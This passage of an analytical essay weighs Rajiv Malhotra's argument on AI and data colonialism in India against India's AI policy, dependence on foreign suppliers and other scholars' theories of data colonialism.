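Malhotra also wanted India to question the technology companies in public and hold them to account, and India has done more of this than he expected. He welcomed the 2021 rules that require large social media companies to appoint staff in India to deal with complaints. The competition authority fined Google 13.4 billion rupees in 2022 for abusing its control of Android, and fined Meta 2.1 billion rupees in 2024 over WhatsApp's data sharing.

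### Is India still ten years behind?

The government's main answer on AI is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024. Its budget is 10,370 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years, according to Business Today (2026). The mission pays for computing power and lets Indian companies and researchers use it cheaply. Malhotra's complaint that India's budget is tiny still holds. The national pool is to have 38,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, according to Gateway House, an Indian foreign policy institute. Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 into a single American data centre in 2024.

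Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, was the first company the mission supported. In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, it released two language models trained from scratch in India. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, the home minister, Amit Shah, said Sarvam shows why the future belongs to India. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the larger model, with 105 billion parameters, beat DeepSeek's R1 on several benchmarks. R1 is a Chinese model from January 2025, so Sarvam was about a year behind on those tests, and the leading companies' models have improved a lot since R1 came out.

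ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) describes the reliance on foreign technology that celebrations of Sarvam's model left out. Sarvam used about 4,000 Nvidia chips, which India can't make. Three foreign companies make the memory in them, two American companies sell the software for designing them, and one Dutch company makes the machines that etch them. The American firm Lightspeed also led Sarvam's $41 million round in 2023, which is the kind of foreign funding Malhotra complains about.

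Malhotra said around 2021 that India was about ten years behind China and the United States in AI, but he includes too much under "AI" for a single figure to cover. Ten years is now much too pessimistic for language models, at least as a measure of what Indian engineers can build. It may be too optimistic for chips, since the factory that the Tata group is building in Gujarat will start with a type of chip that Taiwan's TSMC first mass-produced in 2011.

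Indians disagree about whether to close these gaps. Outlook Business reports that Nandan Nilekani, another Infosys co-founder, and N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), expect more value from applying AI than from racing to build the largest models. ThePrint columnist Kiran Gajendra adds that few investors will fund an Indian frontier model when good American and Chinese ones are free. The state could become the customer, but India sheltered its industries for decades before 1991 and got outdated cars and scarce telephones, so he would set a firm end date for any support. Malhotra admires China for keeping foreign platforms out, but China's protected companies also competed fiercely with one another. Vipra (2025) is closer to Malhotra and says in *Towards AI sovereignty* that a lack of strategic coherence is holding India back.

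### A grand narrative for machines

Malhotra's last and most controversial proposal is that Indian AI should be built on a grand narrative drawn from Vedic thought. He argues on page 324 that AI strengthens whatever values its makers put into it. He says American companies build in their owners' assumptions, while in China the government provides the narrative. He thinks India missed its chance to develop its own.

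His premise is sound. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs BharatGen, makes the same point in Shaastra, saying that models trained mostly on Western text carry assumptions about individuals, society and what counts as a correct answer. Some of the failures involve everyday questions. A model that recommends Tylenol, an American brand, isn't much help to an Indian farmer. The Ho people of Jharkhand cook a flower they call *hari ba*, and a chatbot asked for the recipe explains how to make a vegetable stir-fry instead.

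But these examples don't fit a single national story. Chameli, a Ho speaker who works for a local charity, fears that two larger Indian languages, Hindi and Santhali, will erase hers, because young people find them easier to use online. Karya also runs workshops in which women describe what their families and neighbours forbid them to do, because they want to keep models from repeating these traditional restrictions.

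Malhotra's political use for the narrative is more worrying. On page 359 he writes that AI could become "a force for national stability" if India combined widespread policing with the spread of its grand narrative. He wants AI to "tighten the grip on volatile situations". He counts evangelists and Islamists among the forces breaking India, so Muslims and Christians, about a sixth of the population, have reason to ask whether the stability he wants includes them. He is also proposing that Indians do to one another something similar to what he condemns foreign companies for in much of the book, which is steering Indians through their emotions.

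He could reply that no model is neutral, so Indians can only choose whose values their models reflect. He also says that China's heavy-handed approach would not work in India, and that traditional principles should stay flexible. But the Indian government, unlike an American company, can arrest Indian users, and it has already objected to a model's output. In February 2024 an answer from Google's Gemini included the claim that critics had accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of policies some experts called fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law. Within days the government told platforms to get permission before releasing under-tested models. It dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups protested. India can improve how models handle its languages, medicine and law without giving anyone the power to set an official story.

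### What happens when a supplier cuts India off?

Two recent cases show how much India's dependence matters. The first involved Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49 per cent owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara in July 2025. Days later Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, before the court ruled.

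A decision in Brussels disrupted an Indian refinery through an American company, which is the kind of power Malhotra had warned about. But Nayara found an Indian substitute within days. The government has also moved about 1.2 million of its employees' email accounts to Zoho, another Indian company.

The second case was harder to work around. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Wire reports that Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for every customer, including Americans. India is the second-largest market for Claude, according to Anthropic (2026). TCS had announced a day before the order that it would give Claude to 50,000 employees, and HFS Research (2026) concluded that Indian IT companies would need systems that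 can switch between models. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 1 July. Lawfare, an American legal publication, examined the wider policy in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

The interruption lasted 19 days and affected two models. There is little evidence that it did lasting economic damage in India, and it had more effect on the debate over sovereignty. Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026) quotes Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar calling the ban a "good instigation" for more people to see the need for sovereignty. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI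 Mission's total budget. The journalist Rakshit Kumar says in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

Neither case shows that India must make everything itself. Maya Sherman, a policy researcher, argues in Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026) that no country does. In ThePrint, Gajendra uses India's oil imports to suggest a more practical standard, that a country is independent if it can change suppliers without being punished. He goes too far when he says that sovereignty at one level means nothing if someone can withdraw the level below. A foreign government can switch off a cloud service overnight, but the models an Indian company has downloaded and the chips it already owns would keep working. A chip embargo would do its harm slowly, as machines wore out and rivals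 bought better ones.

India has continued to court the companies Malhotra distrusts. In February 2026 the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, offered foreign firms a tax holiday until 2047 on cloud services sold abroad from Indian data centres. Google has promised $15 billion for a data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft $17.5 billion for cloud and AI across India. The two pledges total about 26 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, and they will bring construction, power lines and skilled work that India could not soon pay for itself. But they won't protect India from another order like the one in June, which applied to foreigners wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to switch off the same models even in a Mumbai data centre.

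## How does his argument differ from other accounts of data colonialism?

In his remedies, Malhotra treats foreign ownership as the problem and Indian ownership as the solution. The best-known academics who compare data collection with colonialism describe the collection much as he does, but they don't think a change of owner would end it.

### Couldry, Mejias and Kwet

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, developed the fullest theory of data colonialism. They define it as an emerging order in which companies continuously extract data from human life for profit. They use "data" in a narrow sense. A shopping list on paper doesn't count, but one typed into Google's Keep app does, because it passes to an outside system whose owner can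 make money from it.

In Couldry and Mejias's account, a company first builds something people use in daily life, such as an app, a platform or an internet-connected fridge. It records what they do and combines the records of many people, since one person's are worth almost nothing alone. The combined data is then used for advertising, logistics or AI. Couldry and Mejias insist that they mean "colonialism" literally. They argue that the seizure of land and labour in the colonies supplied the resources for industrial capitalism, and that the seizure of data is preparing a new stage of capitalism in the same way. One of their examples is the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who relied on an app to remind her to drink water and who, in their theory, is also being colonized.

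Michael Kwet, who has studied technology in South African schools, uses the term "digital colonialism" more narrowly. In *Digital Colonialism* (2019), he argues that American companies dominate poorer countries by controlling the software, hardware and networks that everyone there has to use. Couldry and Mejias object in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021) that he says little about Chinese companies in Africa. Kwet defends his focus on American companies by arguing that they have much greater reach worldwide.

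| | Rajiv Malhotra | Couldry and Mejias | Kwet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is taken | A nation's data, talent and cultural independence | Human life, recorded as data | Control of technology, and the profits from it |
| Who loses | India and other countries without their own AI industry | Everyone, but formerly colonized people most | The global South |
| Who colonizes | The United States and China, through their companies | Companies allied with states, in the West and in China | American companies and the American state |
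| What would end it | Indian platforms built on an Indian grand narrative | Movements across the world that change how societies use data | Free software and common ownership of technology |

Kwet is closest to Malhotra on the problem, since both worry about who controls the code. He differs most from Malhotra on the solution, because he wants code that anyone can read, change and share, while Malhotra wants India to control the code.

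Malhotra overlaps with Couldry and Mejias in his chapter on "moronization", where the victims are users everywhere, Americans included. His national remedy doesn't address this half of his complaint, because an Indian platform funded by advertising would have the same reason to keep its users hooked. But his theory easily explains why a decision in Washington can deprive Indian companies of their software, while a decision in Delhi can't do the same to American ones. This is harder to explain if, as Couldry and Mejias argue, everyone is colonized.

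Couldry and Mejias call India an important player over the longer term, after the West and China, whereas Malhotra presents it only as a country at risk of being colonized.

### A company that came to rule

Rajiv Malhotra's favourite historical comparison is with the East India Company, which began as a trading business in 1600 and came to collect taxes, run courts and command an army in India. On page 116 he predicts that technology companies will gain comparable power by knowing and influencing people, without flags or soldiers. He exaggerates the Company's size. Contrary to his claim, its income never exceeded the British government's. Its army, roughly 200,000 men in the early nineteenth century, was larger than most in Europe but smaller than Napoleon's.

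Allison Stanger, an American political scientist, made the same comparison in a 2025 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reproduces a long excerpt. She is more interested than Malhotra in how the Company's powers grew. Its charter let it set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its business. Seventy-seven years later it could mint coins for the British crown, and by 1765 it was collecting the taxes of about 20 million people in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. She thinks each gain in efficiency excused the next transfer of power.

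Her modern example is Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which got access to US federal payment systems in early 2025 to look for waste. Within weeks its staff could reportedly alter government databases. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes her warning of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". She wants democratic oversight that works as fast as software, and she admires Taiwan, where thousands of citizens have helped shape policy through the online tool Pol.is. She is defending voters against private power, including that of their own countrymen, whereas Malhotra is defending a nation against foreigners.

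The DOGE comparison has not held up well. The Company got Bengal's taxes after defeating the Mughal emperor and his allies in battle, and it kept them for almost a century. Musk got his access from an elected president and left the government within months, and by November 2025 DOGE no longer existed as a separate body. Any data its staff copied may be harder to take back. Stanger's later essay, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), relies less on Musk and argues that a few private firms are setting the rules by which citizens will read, deliberate and decide.

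StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* applies her argument to India and warns that foreign control of information, infrastructure and money could erode the country's sovereignty. No technology company now taxes Indians or judges their lawsuits. Google Pay and PhonePe carry most of India's instant payments, but on a network that Indian banks own and the central bank regulates. They resemble the East India Company when it was a trader with warehouses on the coast, though Malhotra could fairly answer that the Company started that way before it ruled India.

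The East India Company's end is as relevant as its rise. Common Dreams reports that the historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, thinks governments still have the tools to break up today's corporate giants but lack the nerve to use them. The British Parliament did act, tightening its control over the Company from 1773, and in 1858 the Crown took over the Company's territories. But taking power away from a company helps the people under it only if they gain some of that power, and the change did little to liberate Indians, who were now ruled by the British government instead.

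### Can there be colonialism without conquest?

An obvious objection to all these theories is that colonizers killed people, while people join Facebook voluntarily. The media scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord raised it against Couldry and Mejias in 2019 and suggested "data extractivism" as a more accurate term. In *Data Grab* (2024), Mejias and Couldry themselves put the number of Indians who died at British hands at 100 million. That estimate depends heavily on which death rate is treated as normal, but famines alone killed tens of millions under British rule.

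Couldry and Mejias reply that violence was one method among several. As colonial rule became established, it relied on law and science for much of what soldiers had done at first. Throughout, a few people claimed the world's resources as theirs to take, and Couldry and Mejias see the same claim when AI companies treat everything humanity has written as training material. They accept that physical violence plays a smaller part today, and concede in *Data Grab* that any number of people can use the same data, which is not true of land.

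On consent, they compare the terms of service that users click through with the *Requerimiento* of 1513, a demand for submission that Spanish conquistadors read out, in Spanish, to people who couldn't understand it. Their modern example is a clause in the terms of Google's Chrome browser that gave Google a perpetual licence to whatever users posted through it. They date it to 2007, but Chrome came out in September 2008, and Google withdrew the clause within days because users who had read it complained. The Spaniards did not withdraw their demand when a Cenú chief objected that their Pope must be drunk. Google's announcement in 2023 that it might train AI on anything publicly available online, which the book also cites, is a better example because people who had posted years earlier had never had a chance to refuse.

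In a 2024 interview with D’Alton, the two authors say the new order is being built on "force, rather than choice". That is too strong for most apps, though a worker whose employer gives orders only through WhatsApp has little choice. The two are careful to say that data extraction is not a new slavery. Malhotra is less careful when he writes on page 177 that people "willingly enter a system of digital slavery", since slaves did not enter slavery willingly.

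The objection is weaker against his national argument. A person who agrees to share her own data can't agree on India's behalf to a future in which all the large platforms are foreign. Millions of sensible individual choices can add up to a dependence that nobody chose. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't make the dependence colonial, since countries also come to depend on foreign oil or aircraft without being conquered.

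### Indology as surveillance

Malhotra also compares the platforms to Indology, the Western study of India's languages, texts and customs. He argues on page 303 that this colonial surveillance helped the British decide how to treat each group, and that American departments of South Asian studies continued it after the Second World War. In his view, the platforms now do the same thing with better tools.

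British officials wanted knowledge they could use. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the Company's governor of Bengal, decided that its courts would apply Hindu and Muslim law to family matters, so judges needed translations of the legal texts. The historian Bernard Cohn later argued that dictionaries, surveys and censuses helped the British to govern. But much of the leading Sanskrit scholarship of the nineteenth century was German, and Germany ruled no part of India. A translated law book also contains nothing about a particular villager. Platforms are much closer to the census, which sorted Indians by religion and caste from the 1870s, and to fingerprinting, which the Bengal police turned into a working system in the 1890s.

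The comparison is stronger if the harm lies in how the British classified people rather than in what they learned. Chinmayi Arun (2025) makes this point in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a review of *Data Grab*. She thinks it misleading to compare data with land or oil, because data has no raw form and somebody always chooses the categories. She sees recording people badly as more like rebuilding a seafaring community's towns without piers than like stealing its oil. The 1901 census of British India is a clear example. Its commissioner, Herbert Risley, tried to rank castes by social standing, which set off a flood of petitions from castes that wanted a higher place. Malhotra's case would be stronger if he made this argument instead of saying that foreigners "pilfered" India's data.

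Couldry and Mejias use a concept much like his "Western universalism". They take it from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used "coloniality" for a pattern of power in which, among other things, Europeans mistook their own worldview for universal reason. But they want many traditions of knowledge to coexist, with indigenous and marginalized people taking the lead. One of their examples, as Arun notes, is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand that records its own language on its own terms. Malhotra speaks for a civilization of more than a billion people, which raises the question of who gets to define it.

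### Who speaks for a decolonized India?

Dheepa Sundaram, a scholar of Hindu studies at the University of Denver, argues in *The neocolonial futurism of US Hindutva* (The Immanent Frame, 2022) that Hindu nationalists in America borrow the language of anticolonial movements to defend the power of India's Hindu majority. In her reading, Malhotra's decolonization means taking India back for Hindus and removing Western influences, including ideas of racial equality and religious tolerance. She says he treats only the right kind of Hindu "insiders" as qualified to speak about Hinduism. She writes as much about the Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, as about Malhotra, and she mentions *Snakes in the Ganga* but not AI or his book about it.

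Malhotra doesn't discuss AI in his answer, *Rebutting The Latest Woke Attack On Hindu Universalism By Western Academia*, either. He says nobody can homogenize a religion that has no single book, prophet or deity. He rejects V. D. Savarkar's idea that Hindus are a race. He isn't fond of the word "Hindutva", which Savarkar made a political doctrine, but fully supports what it stands for. He asks why Hindus can't have their own universalism if Chinese and Islamic scholars can. He adds that he asked the journal to print a reply but that it gave him no opportunity.

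Malhotra answers the charge of racism well, but he is less convincing on who belongs in India. He says clearly and generously that today's Muslims and Christians bear no guilt for what earlier rulers did, yet he also writes that India's Muslim and Christian minorities "came as foreign conquerors". Most of them descend from Indians who converted, and later in the same article he lists Syrian Christians among the refugees whom Hindus took in. If he wants AI platforms to carry a shared national story, it matters a great deal whether that story presents Muslims and Christians as the descendants of invaders.

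### Ambani, Gandhi and the Communists

Indian politicians and businessmen with little else in common also talk about data colonies. In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries and one of Asia's richest men, urged Prime Minister Modi to keep Indian data in India and start a national movement "against data colonisation". He said Indians' data should belong to them and not to companies, "especially global corporations". Mohan (2019), in *Raja Mandala*, points out that Ambani was preparing to compete with Amazon and Walmart in Indian retail at the time. Jack Ma of the Chinese company Alibaba, who wanted to sell across borders, was meanwhile calling for fewer barriers to online trade.

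In 2020 Ambani sold almost 10 per cent of his digital company, Jio Platforms, to Facebook and nearly 8 per cent to Google, for about $10 billion in total. Despite his movement against data colonization, he was evidently willing to accept the colonizers as minority shareholders.

Rahul Gandhi, who leads the opposition in the lower house, warned Parliament in 2026 that India could become a "data colony". Ambani had asked Modi's government for protection, whereas Gandhi used the phrase to accuse the government of not protecting the country.

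The Communist weekly *People's Democracy* prefers the term "data imperialism". Parat (2025), in *The Dark Age of Data Imperialism*, argues that users of AI products do unpaid work by training them, and that companies offer these products free in India to addict the young before raising prices. He wants a tax on companies that profit from national data, publicly owned platforms built on open standards, and a common front of developing countries at the United Nations. India had a similar tax, a 6 per cent levy on payments to foreign companies for online advertising, but abolished it in April 2025 during trade talks with the United States. Parat is less reliable on numbers, saying that UNCTAD finds over 90 per cent of data centre capacity in North America and Europe, which would leave almost nothing for China.

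Malhotra agrees with Parat about charging for data and with Ambani about Indian ownership. These two aims can conflict, because a tax on everyone who profits from Indians' data would fall on Jio as well as Google.

### Extraction inside India

If Indian companies replaced the foreign ones, India would benefit by keeping more of the profit and tax, and its courts could reach the owners. But shareholders such as Ambani would gain the most, and users might notice little change. Ambani's company Jio began in 2016 with the tactic that Parat condemns. It gave away calls and data for about six months, several rivals collapsed or merged, and in 2024 it raised its prices by 12 to 25 per cent. It also brought cheap internet to hundreds of millions of Indians, just as Google brought them free email.

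The Indian government would gain too, and not always at foreigners' expense. Malhotra welcomed the 2021 rules for their complaints officers, but they also require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message when the authorities lawfully demand it. WhatsApp challenged this in court, saying it would have to break its encryption. An Indian company that depended on the government for licences might find it harder to refuse. The government has also made money from data. In 2019 the transport minister told Parliament that it had earned 650 million rupees by giving 87 private companies and 32 public bodies access to its vehicle and driving licence records. Malhotra would have called it pilfering if Google had obtained those records without paying. The government dropped the policy of selling access the next year over privacy concerns.

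Malhotra constantly criticizes powerful Indians, but nearly always for helping foreigners. On page 303 he compares them with the eighteenth-century elites who collaborated with the British. When he complains about the Kumbh Mela, he asks why Indian universities didn't get the work, not whether the pilgrims had agreed to it. On page 299 he calls it a "silver lining" that Indian employees are willing to let surveillance systems monitor their work habits.

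Rajiv Malhotra comes nearest to a general principle in his interview about the book, where he says a serious ethical problem arises when a person becomes an object "controlled by whoever is controlling this AI machine". "Whoever" would include Reliance and the Indian government, but he goes on to talk about foreigners.
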